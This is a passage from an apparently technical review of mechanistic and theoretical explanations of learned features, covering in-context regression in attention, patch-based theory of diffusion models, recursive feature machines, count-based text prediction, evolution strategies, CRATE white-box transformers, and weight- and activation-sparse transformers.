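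By then the loss had dropped from 8.00, the level of pure guessing, to 5.35, which is equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely words. The model was therefore still poor when its weights began to diverge from the formula. Cosine similarity also compares only the weights' direction, not their size.

Im and colleagues then looked at Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with feed-forward layers and many attention heads. Its weights don't link tokens directly, so they fed in one token at a time and compared the similarities between tokens at each layer with the predicted ones. Early in training, the agreement was very strong in nearly every layer, but it then faded, starting with the earlier layers. Feeding in single tokens can't test how the model uses a whole sentence, and Im's team acknowledge that the predicted features change the model's text only slightly. The formulas explain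 how training begins, but nobody could use them instead of training the model.

### Regression inside a prompt

A Transformer can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For simple regression, the algebra shows how attention could do this by running gradient descent.

Take the two points of the toy problem, (1, 2) and (2, 3), and put them in a prompt with a new input x = 3. Linear attention is attention without softmax, so each value simply counts in proportion to the dot product of query and key. Let the new input be the query, the example inputs the keys and the example answers the values. With a factor of 0.1, the output is

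0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 × 3) = 2.4

One step of gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 0.1 gives w = 0.8, and 0.8 × 3 is also 2.4. If the same layer subtracts its predictions from the stored answers, the answers become 1.2 and 1.4. A second layer then adds 0.1 × (1.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2) = 0.4 to the implied w, bringing it to 1.2, the same value that the second step of descent reached. Each further layer can perform another step.

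Training would have to find the factor, but in a simple case a formula gives it. Suppose each prompt has n examples with y = wx, where w is random with mean zero and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution. The layer predicts c × (average of yx) × (new x). The expected squared error is a parabola in c, with its minimum at

c = n/(n + 2)

With ten examples, c is 0.83 and the error is a sixth of the variance of the answers. Least squares would make no error on these noiseless examples, so a single layer has learned the best single step but not the best method. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) derives equations for how the weights of such a layer change during training when the inputs have many dimensions.

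The fact that a layer could run gradient descent is not evidence that a language model does so when its prompt contains examples. Language models have softmax and feed-forward layers, and they train on text instead of regression problems. They could also reach similar answers by another method, just as the clock and pizza networks use different methods for addition.

### Images assembled from patches

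A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Its network learns to do this by estimating the noise added to training images.

The best possible estimate has a closed form. Suppose the noisy image is a times the original plus noise of variance v. The best guess at the original is an average of all the training images, each with a weight proportional to

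exp(−‖noisy image − a × training image‖² / 2v)

As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to one training image, and the process ends in an exact copy of it. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore only reproduce its training data. Real diffusion models make new images, so something must keep them from reaching that loss.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace this to two limits of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of nearby pixels, and the network applies the same filters everywhere, so it doesn't know where in the image a patch is. The best guess under both limits is

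pixel = Σ (weight of patch) × (centre pixel of patch)

The sum runs over all training patches, regardless of position, and the weights are computed as before, with patches in place of whole images. When a patch overlaps the edge of the image, its position can be inferred from the overlap, so the full formula uses only training patches that overlap the edge in the same way.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black (−1) and one all white (1). Suppose the patches are 3 × 3, with a² = ½ and v = ½. If the nine noisy values in a pixel's patch add up to 1, the white patch is 17 times as likely as the black one, and the estimate for the pixel is 0.89. The estimate for a distant pixel depends on a different patch, so that pixel may turn black. The result can be any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Two training images therefore yield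 a huge number of new ones, each a mosaic of training patches.

Kamb and Ganguli started the formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the finished images. For the best network on each of four collections of small images, the formula explained 94 to 96 per cent of the variation between pixels in the median image. It also predicted mistakes, such as the three-legged trousers that networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew. In the last steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture is drawn without information about how many legs the rest already has.

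The formula still depends slightly on training. Patches must be large at the start and small at the end, and Kamb and Ganguli calibrated their size at each stage to trained networks. The formula also doesn't save computation when generating images. The training images in CIFAR-10 contain about 51 million patches, and the formula compares all of them with every patch of the new image at every step. It is among the most accurate explanations of a trained network, but a developer would still train the network to generate images.

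The theory fits some networks better than others. One type of convolutional network trained on faces did learn where each patch was in the image, so a version of the formula restricted to patches from the same position described it better. Networks with attention depart further from the theory because attention lets distant pixels influence one another directly. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median agreement dropped to about 77 per cent. The 2024 version of Kamb and Ganguli's paper put this figure at 75 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the formula that only copies training images.

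In many of these pictures, the network with attention seemed to turn part of the formula's mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background. One picture showed a recognisable dog with three eyes, placed where the mosaic had similar features. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network with a single attention layer at the end. Its analysis suggests that attention makes distant patches consistent with one another, and on a simple artificial dataset, images were far more consistent with the attention layer than without it.

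## Kernel machines, count tables and other learners without backpropagation

The formulas for word embeddings and for a Transformer's first steps each apply to one kind of network. A more general test of whether learned features depend on backpropagation is to give the same data to a learner that doesn't use it. Researchers have tried this with kernel machines that learn features, with tables of counts, and with random changes to a network's weights.

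### Recursive feature machines

Kernel regression predicts from similarities to the training examples and finds its weights by solving linear equations, but its measure of similarity is fixed in advance. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, adapt the measure to the task. Their method, the recursive feature machine, appeared in *Science* in 2024. It uses a matrix called the average gradient outer product:

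M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the slope of the prediction with respect to the input, not the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each diagonal entry of M is the average squared slope for one coordinate of the input, so it is large if changing that coordinate changes the prediction a lot. The other entries measure whether two coordinates tend to move the prediction in the same direction.

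The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, so that every input counts equally.
2. Solve kernel regression, measuring the squared distance between x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
3. Compute M afresh from the slopes of the resulting predictor at the training examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

Suppose each example has two inputs and the right answer is always the first input. The training examples are the corners of a square: (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the answer 1, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the answer −1. Let the similarity of two points be ½ raised to the power of a quarter of their squared distance. Neighbouring corners then have a similarity of 0.5 and opposite corners 0.25. Solving the equations gives weights of 1.33 for the first two examples and −1.33 for the others.

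This predictor fits all four examples, but it depends on the second input too, because every similarity shrinks as a point moves away from the data. At the corners, its slope is 0.69 for the first input and 0.23 or −0.23 for the second. The products of the two slopes cancel out across the corners, so M has only diagonal entries, 0.48 and 0.053. Dividing by the larger one, as a later version of the method does, gives the second input a ninth of the weight of the first. The next rounds continue the process:

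| Round | Weight of the second input | Prediction for (1, 3), where the answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.996 |

The training error is zero in every round, and only the measure of distance changes. There is no network to backpropagate through. On large data sets, some fast solvers for the linear equations in step 2 use gradient descent, but solving those equations is a convex problem.

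### The same matrix in trained networks

Radhakrishnan's team based their choice of M on the hypothesis that neural networks learn features in the same way. If W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW describes which input directions the layer amplifies. They claim that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular data sets, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

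The matrix can also show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 91 per cent accuracy, but the matrix's values were largest at the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the claim only in restricted settings, such as training on a single example or training one layer at a time. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a different formula from first principles. Weight decay adds ½λ‖W‖² to the loss. When training has converged, the total slope with respect to W is zero:

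λW + ∂L/∂W = 0

Multiplying by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ is the slope of the loss on that example with respect to hᵢ. This holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, in any architecture.

A task built to separate the two formulas has the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every example is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point only the first two inputs affect the answer, so they dominate the average gradient outer product. But the network must also compute the rare x₃x₄ term, and most of the weight goes to that term because it is 50 times larger. The new formula had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the trained weights, and the older one had less than 0.068.

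Few real data sets are this contrived. For one class of kernels, Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that the two matrices have the same form and differ only in how they measure the similarity between training examples. In modular addition, the two measures were almost proportional. This helps explain why the original guess usually works.

The theorem is exact, but it requires weight decay and describes only the end of training. During most of training on CIFAR-10, its matrix correlated poorly with the weights. Neither formula gives a network's features from the data alone, since both need the slopes of an already trained predictor. A recursive feature machine gets those slopes from kernel regression instead.

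### Results on tabular data

Tabular data have a row for each case and a column for each property, such as the age, size or location of a house. On the 121 tabular data sets, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy and took 40 minutes, while neural networks averaged 79.4 per cent and took five hours. A kernel with a fixed measure of similarity reached 83.8 per cent, so most of the lead over networks came from the kernel, and learning features added the other 1.6 points.

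Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to larger data sets in *xRFM*. Solving the equations directly requires a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, which has 3.6 billion entries for 60,000 examples. xRFM first splits the data in half along the direction that affects the prediction most, and keeps splitting until no part has more than 60,000 examples. It then learns separate features for each part. The researchers also tried more kinds of kernel, and sometimes kept only the diagonal of M, which suits data whose columns have separate meanings.

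xRFM had the lowest error of all the methods compared on 100 regression data sets from the TALENT benchmark. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| xRFM | 0.311 |
| TabPFN-v2, a Transformer pre-trained for tabular data | 0.323 |
| RealMLP, a carefully tuned neural network | 0.329 |
| CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.336 |
| XGBoost, another ensemble of decision trees | 0.355 |
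| Kernel regression with fixed similarity | 0.373 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.418 |

xRFM's lead over TabPFN-v2 is small, and the benchmark's code limited TabPFN-v2 to 10,000 examples per data set to avoid running out of memory. On 200 classification data sets, xRFM ranked third. On a second benchmark, it was among the top three for regression but not first.

So a method without backpropagation can match the best networks on tabular data. This is a favourable case, though, because ensembles of decision trees have long competed well with networks there. Deep learning's largest advantages have been in language and images.

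### Grokking without a network

Modular addition is a harder test, because the learner has to discover how the numbers are ordered. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (*Emergence in non-neural models*, 2024) trained recursive feature machines on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose steeply to 100 per cent, as in the Transformers that grokked.

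Unlike the jump in Nanda's Transformer, this one can't come from weight decay removing memorised answers, because the kernel machine fits the training answers exactly in every round. The test loss was also flat at first, but the feature matrix improved from the start.

In the part of M that links the first number a to the second number b, the entries came to depend only on the difference between a and b modulo p. With p = 7, for example, the entries for 3 and 5, for 4 and 6, and for 5 and 0 would all be equal. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared after the team reordered the numbers so that multiplication became addition.

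To test whether the circulant pattern was enough, Mallinar and colleagues filled a circulant matrix with random values and used it to transform the inputs of an ordinary kernel machine. The machine learned modular addition without learning any features, and did better than the recursive method. The transformation also helped neural networks. With 17.5 per cent of the problems used for training, networks given transformed inputs reached 100 per cent accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

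Networks trained on the original inputs also developed circulant patterns. The team proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices, trained on every possible problem, carries out the Fourier algorithm that Nanda's team found in a Transformer. Unlike the method used in the experiments, the proof uses a separate matrix for each possible answer. The team only conjectures that something similar happens when the machine learns from part of the data. Still, these results are good evidence that neither grokking nor the features behind it require backpropagation.

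### Symmetric and corrupted training sets

The kernel method can fail even when the training set is almost complete. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained it on every sum modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as 4 + 4. It got none of the doubles right. When they removed one more sum at random from the 3,660 in the training set, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98 per cent with one kind of kernel. Another kind reached 91 per cent only after about 200 sums were removed.

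The cause is a symmetry in the original training set, where every sum such as 3 + 5 has a mirror image, 5 + 3. As a result, the feature matrix encodes only that swapping the numbers leaves the answer unchanged, which doesn't help with 4 + 4. Removing one sum but not its mirror image breaks the symmetry. Removing any number of sums together with their mirror images made no difference.

They confirmed this by starting the method with a matrix that already encoded the swap and training it on a random half of the sums modulo 29. The method answered a new sum correctly exactly when its mirror image was in the training set. A random selection of sums is almost never perfectly symmetric, so the problem should rarely arise by accident. Tomàs and colleagues add that other models may behave differently on the same data.

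Wrong labels are a more practical problem. In the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) replaced some of the training answers in modular arithmetic with wrong ones. With 32 per cent of the labels wrong, neural networks got over 80 per cent of new problems right, and the recursive feature machine scored 68 percentage points lower.

The feature step causes the failure on the noisy data, not the regression step. An ordinary kernel machine did far better on that data when Pasternak gave it features from the first layer of a trained network, and random circulant features also helped a great deal. The feature step likely fails because a predictor that fits every wrong label exactly has to bend around each one, and these bends contribute to the slopes in M.

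The method also did worse than neural networks when some examples appeared several times in the training set and others were missing. Its accuracy depended mainly on how many different examples the training set contained. Pasternak proposed multiplying the labels by the inverse of the similarity table before solving. With noisy labels, this closed 64 per cent of the gap to neural networks on average.

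Radhakrishnan's team hoped that their approach might eventually reduce the cost of training language models, but it faces two obstacles. For a trillion training tokens, a full table of similarities would have 10²⁴ entries, and if the data were split, the model fitted to each part could not learn from the others. The method also learns only one linear transformation of the raw input, like the first layer of a network, whereas a language model builds new features from earlier ones over dozens of layers.

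### Predicting text from counts

Count tables have no learned features, so they test how much of a language model's ability could come from the amount of data alone. An n-gram model looks up the last few tokens in a collection of text and predicts whatever followed them most often. In 2024, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built infini-gram, which extended this method to contexts of any length and to 5 trillion tokens of text. Infini-gram finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the collection and counts what came next.

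Infini-gram's top prediction was correct for 47 per cent of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29 per cent for a table that used only the previous four tokens. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, Infini-gram's accuracy was above 75 per cent.

But long matches are often unavailable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, and 5 trillion tokens of text can contain at most 5 trillion of them. If a writer uses an unusual word, there may be no match that extends back past it, and the table's prediction then uses nothing before that word. Counts of what follows "happy" also don't affect the table's predictions after "glad", whereas a network can apply what it learned about one word to the other because training gives them similar vectors.

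Counts can still describe many of a Transformer's predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen compared small Transformers with count-based rules, some of which skip or ignore particular tokens in the context. The Transformers' top predictions matched those of the best-fitting rules for 79 per cent of tokens in TinyStories and 68 per cent in Wikipedia. Nguyen chose the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the Transformer predicted. The rules can't replace the network because they include no way to choose which one to apply to a new text.

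### Training by random perturbation

Evolution strategies keep the network but replace backpropagation. They change all the weights at random, measure the loss, and move the weights towards the changes that worked best. In one common version, each random direction ε gives an estimate of the gradient:

ε × [L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε)] / 2σ

where σ is the size of the change. In the original toy problem, with w = 0 and a change of 0.1 either way, the losses are 5.725 and 7.325. Their difference divided by 0.2 is −8, which is exactly the slope.

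Two measurements are enough to estimate the gradient when a model has one parameter. With a billion parameters, a single random direction captures on average only a billionth of the gradient's squared length, so the estimate is extremely noisy. But the method avoids the extra memory that backpropagation needs, and it also works when the measure of success has no slope, such as whether an answer is right or wrong.

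Most successes in training language models without backpropagation start from weights that backpropagation produced. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Sadhika Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on a single 80-gigabyte chip. With backpropagation and Adam, the same chip could hold only a 2.7-billion-parameter model. They argue that after pre-training, the loss on a new task curves sharply in only a few directions, so noise in the gradient estimates does less harm than the number of parameters suggests.

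*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to post-training, in place of reinforcement learning. The team adjusted all the weights of models with billions of parameters, using only 30 randomly changed copies at each step. The models had already learned language by gradient descent, so the results show only that random changes can adapt a capable model, not create one.

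*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) trains a recurrent language model from random weights without backpropagation, using only whole-number arithmetic. It builds each random change to the weights from two thin matrices, which reduces the computation needed and lets the computer test huge numbers of copies at once. The model was tiny compared with those trained by backpropagation.

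## Networks designed to be interpretable

Researchers can build a network that should be easier to interpret, and still train it by gradient descent, instead of searching an ordinary network for structure after training. One approach derives the layers from a mathematical objective, so that each layer has a known purpose. If this works, designers could derive architectures from principles instead of finding them by trial and error. Another approach forces most of a network's weights or activations to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace when working out what the trained weights compute.

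### The coding rate

The best-developed derivation starts from data compression. It assumes that a good representation places tokens of the same kind in the same low-dimensional subspace, such as a line or a plane, and tokens of different kinds in different subspaces. To measure this, it uses the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to record a set of vectors to within an error ε. For N vectors of d numbers each, stored as the columns of a matrix Z, the coding rate is

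R(Z) = ½ ln det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ)

The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. For two vectors of length 1 in a plane, with ε = 0.5, the factor in front of ZZᵀ is 4. If the vectors are parallel, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the coding rate is ½ ln 9 = 1.10. If they are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are 5, and the rate is ½ ln 25 = 1.61. Parallel vectors take less information to record because they vary in only one direction.

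The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to make this quantity as large as possible:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ × (number of non-zero entries in Z)

Rᶜ is the compression term. It projects the tokens onto each of several subspaces, applies the same formula to each projection (with the dimension of the subspace in place of d), and adds up the results. A high R spreads the tokens out overall, while a low Rᶜ keeps them compact within the subspaces. If the two subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes of the plane, the terms are:

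| The two vectors | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, both halfway between the axes | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 4 |
| Parallel, both on the horizontal axis | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Perpendicular, both halfway between the axes | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 4 |
| Perpendicular, one on each axis | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 2 |

R − Rᶜ is the same for both perpendicular pairs. Only the count of non-zero entries favours the pair that lies on the axes.

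### From the objective to a Transformer

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) derives a network called CRATE from this objective by unrolling an optimisation procedure, which means making each of its steps a layer. Every CRATE layer has two parts.

The first part compresses the tokens by taking a gradient step meant to lower Rᶜ. The exact gradient contains the inverse of a large matrix of dot products between tokens. Yu's team approximated it and applied softmax to the dot products, which gives

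Y = Z + step size × Σ Uₖ(UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

where the columns of Uₖ span the k-th subspace. This is attention with one head per subspace. An ordinary head has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but here Uₖᵀ does all three jobs.

The second part makes the tokens sparse:

new Z = ReLU(Y + βDᵀ(Y − DY) − βλ)

D is a learned matrix whose columns are patterns, and the aim is to describe each token using only a few of them. The middle term improves the description, and subtracting βλ removes small entries. If D is the identity matrix and βλ = 0.1, the token (0.8, 0.05, −0.3) becomes (0.7, 0, 0). This step replaces the feed-forward layer.

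A CRATE layer has about a quarter as many parameters as an ordinary Transformer layer. With vectors of length d, the ordinary layer has about 12d² parameters, 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward layer. The CRATE layer has about 3d², in three matrices: one for all the subspaces together, one for the output of attention, and D.

Yu's team reported strong performance in image classification, in filling in missing parts of images, and in language models patterned on BERT and GPT-2. In the shorter original paper, also called *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), they wrote that they had kept their design as basic as possible and were not trying to compete with heavily engineered Transformers. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes CRATE as matching the vision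 Transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. Both descriptions can be right if the 2026 paper is comparing CRATE with a plain vision Transformer rather than the best available.

The evidence on language is weaker. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention* (Wen, Huang and Li, 2025) leaves language out of its experiments because flat subspaces have trouble adapting to every kind of data. *PRISM* (Huang, 2026), a preliminary report, describes a related language model that had a lower loss than a GPT-2-style baseline on TinyStories. But the model had 50 million parameters and the baseline had 22 million, so the comparison is weak evidence for the design.

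### Does compression explain deep networks?

Yi Ma, who leads this line of research, and his co-authors argue much more broadly in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) that convolutional networks, ResNets and Transformers can all be interpreted as unrolled optimisation algorithms that compress data a little more at each layer. On this view, engineers could have deduced the designs they found by trial and error.

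Even if this is right, it explains the structure of a layer, not what the layer learns. Gradient descent still has to find the subspaces and the patterns in D by reducing an ordinary loss, such as classification error. Someone who knows that a head compresses tokens towards some subspace still doesn't know what that subspace represents.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, checked whether CRATE's layers do what the derivation intends, and found that the attention step does the opposite. The compression term is a sum of logarithms of eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue s close to 1,

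ln s ≈ (s − 1) − ½(s − 1)²

The derivation drops the first term on the right and takes a descent step on the second. At s = 1.5, the slope of ln s is 0.67, so descent would make s smaller, as intended. But the second term alone has a slope of −0.5, so descent on it makes s larger. When Hu's team passed random tokens through 12 attention-only layers, every layer raised the quantity it was supposed to lower.

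Reversing the sign of the attention step corrects this. Hu's team trained that version and three others on small photographs:

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict form of the derivation | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Sign reversed, so that attention compresses | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE as built, with a separately learned output matrix | 86.67% | 62.40% |

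Correcting the sign helps, but the two most accurate versions depart from the derivation. One transposes the output matrix, which the theory does not justify, and the other uses a separate output matrix, which Yu's team introduced because it improved performance.

Training doesn't improve the objective either. In networks with random weights, the objective improved over roughly the first nine of the 12 layers, but it got worse at almost every layer as training went on. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained network compresses too much, and that training restores information needed for the task. Yu's team had reported that trained CRATE networks learn to compress and sparsify. Both findings can hold, because a trained network can still compress further from one layer to the next, but less than it did before training.

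The objective seems to have some connection with generalisation. Among CRATE variants of the same width, it predicted the gap between training and validation loss better than 22 other measures, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The next best, based on the margin, had a correlation of 0.42. For CRATE as built, adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on each data set.

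### One objective, many architectures

Researchers have derived several quite different kinds of layer from the same objective, which suggests that the objective does not determine the architecture.

The Token Statistics Transformer, or ToST, is derived by rewriting the compression term without dot products between tokens. For each subspace, the layer computes how strongly each token belongs to it and how much the tokens vary along each of its directions. It then shrinks the tokens, most strongly along the directions with the least variation. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the layer's computation but quadruples the number of comparisons in ordinary attention. According to Liu and colleagues, ToST performs better than CRATE. Their own version, which learns the tokens' membership of subspaces separately from the subspaces, beat ToST by 1.08 to 1.45 percentage points on ImageNet.

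*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2027) moves the term R(Z) into the training loss and solves for the remaining terms. The network's layers contain only attention and a ReLU, with no equivalent of the feed-forward matrices. It has about 31 per cent fewer parameters than CRATE and reached 88.88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with CRATE's 89.18 per cent under the same training method.

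Wen's team showed that a modified version of the objective can yield softmax attention, linear attention or a form that only rescales each channel, depending on which vectors represent the tokens. They acknowledge that their approximation reverses a sign, and they use a learned step size to absorb the reversal. Gradient descent can therefore determine whether the layer compresses the tokens or spreads them out.

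The objective is clearly useful for inventing layers, some of which need less compute than the originals. But it can't explain why ordinary Transformers compare every pair of tokens or have feed-forward layers, since it also leads to networks that lack both features. Researchers choose among these derivations by testing the resulting networks, much as they choose among architectures that have no such derivation.

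### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the other approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained Transformers on Python code and, after every step of the optimiser, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

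The models also had an ordinary dense table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current one, so the sparse weights didn't have to memorise which tokens often follow which.

To measure how readable the models were, Gao's team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that still reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. They measured the circuit's size by counting the non-zero weights connecting its units.

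Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on Python code. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. One neuron in an early feed-forward layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
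2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, which carries the type of mark to the last token and raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. The same number of brackets therefore gives a weaker signal in a longer list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao's team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that sparse and dense models solve the task in similar ways.

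That is a strong test of the description, but Gao's team explained only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a broader approach by testing weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

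### Sparse neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes a small Transformer's activations sparse while keeping its weights dense. It widens the feed-forward layers and lets only the K most active neurons in each layer pass on their output. Because each layer has many neurons but uses only a few at a time, each neuron has to specialise.

They trained 35 models on TinyStories and fitted a formula for the loss:

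L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the feed-forward layer divided by the length of the token vectors. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6 per cent, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1 per cent. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. The formula fits the 35 models well, but it has no constant term for the loss that no model can remove, so it may not hold for much larger models.

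Their main model had 8,192 neurons in each of five layers, with 8 active at a time. They gave its neurons the same kind of description test as the features of sparse autoencoders. Guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | Description score |
|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 |
| Dense model of the same width | 0.667 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 0.605 |

Random networks can also get high description scores, so interventions give better evidence. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95 per cent of that probability, and removing them reduced it to a fifth. Setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough.

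Because the model's neurons are known, researchers can also use it to test methods that look for features after training. Korznikov's team gave a sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. The directions it found had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest true directions. A transcoder, which imitates the whole feed-forward layer, reached 0.709.

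### The price of readability

At equal loss, the Sparse Transformer's feed-forward layers are eight times as wide as the dense model's. Excluding embeddings, it has about 22 million parameters instead of 4 million. Computation need not increase as much, because a program has to calculate all 8,192 activations but can then ignore all except 8. The feed-forward layers then take about four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's.

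Weight sparsity requires far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips multiply full matrices much faster than matrices with a few scattered nonzero entries. But weight sparsity lets people follow the connections in a model as well as describe its individual neurons. The Sparse Transformer also has neurons that people can describe, but each one still connects to every number in the token vector, and the attention layers remain dense.

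There is no comparable figure for CRATE's penalty for interpretability at equal loss. The closest is the gap of nearly 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 between the strictly derived version and the one its designers used.

None of these networks is close to the size of a modern language model. Researchers have trained CRATE's successors on ImageNet, and the larger PRISM model has 124 million parameters, about 1/1,400 as many as GPT-3. The Sparse Transformer has only been tried on simple children's stories. Gao's team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They would like to build a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, and at the present overhead an equally capable sparse model would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

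Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with simple maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. When they edited the sparse model's activations to change the type of quotation mark and translated the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and suggest training such sparse models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, to limit the computation required.
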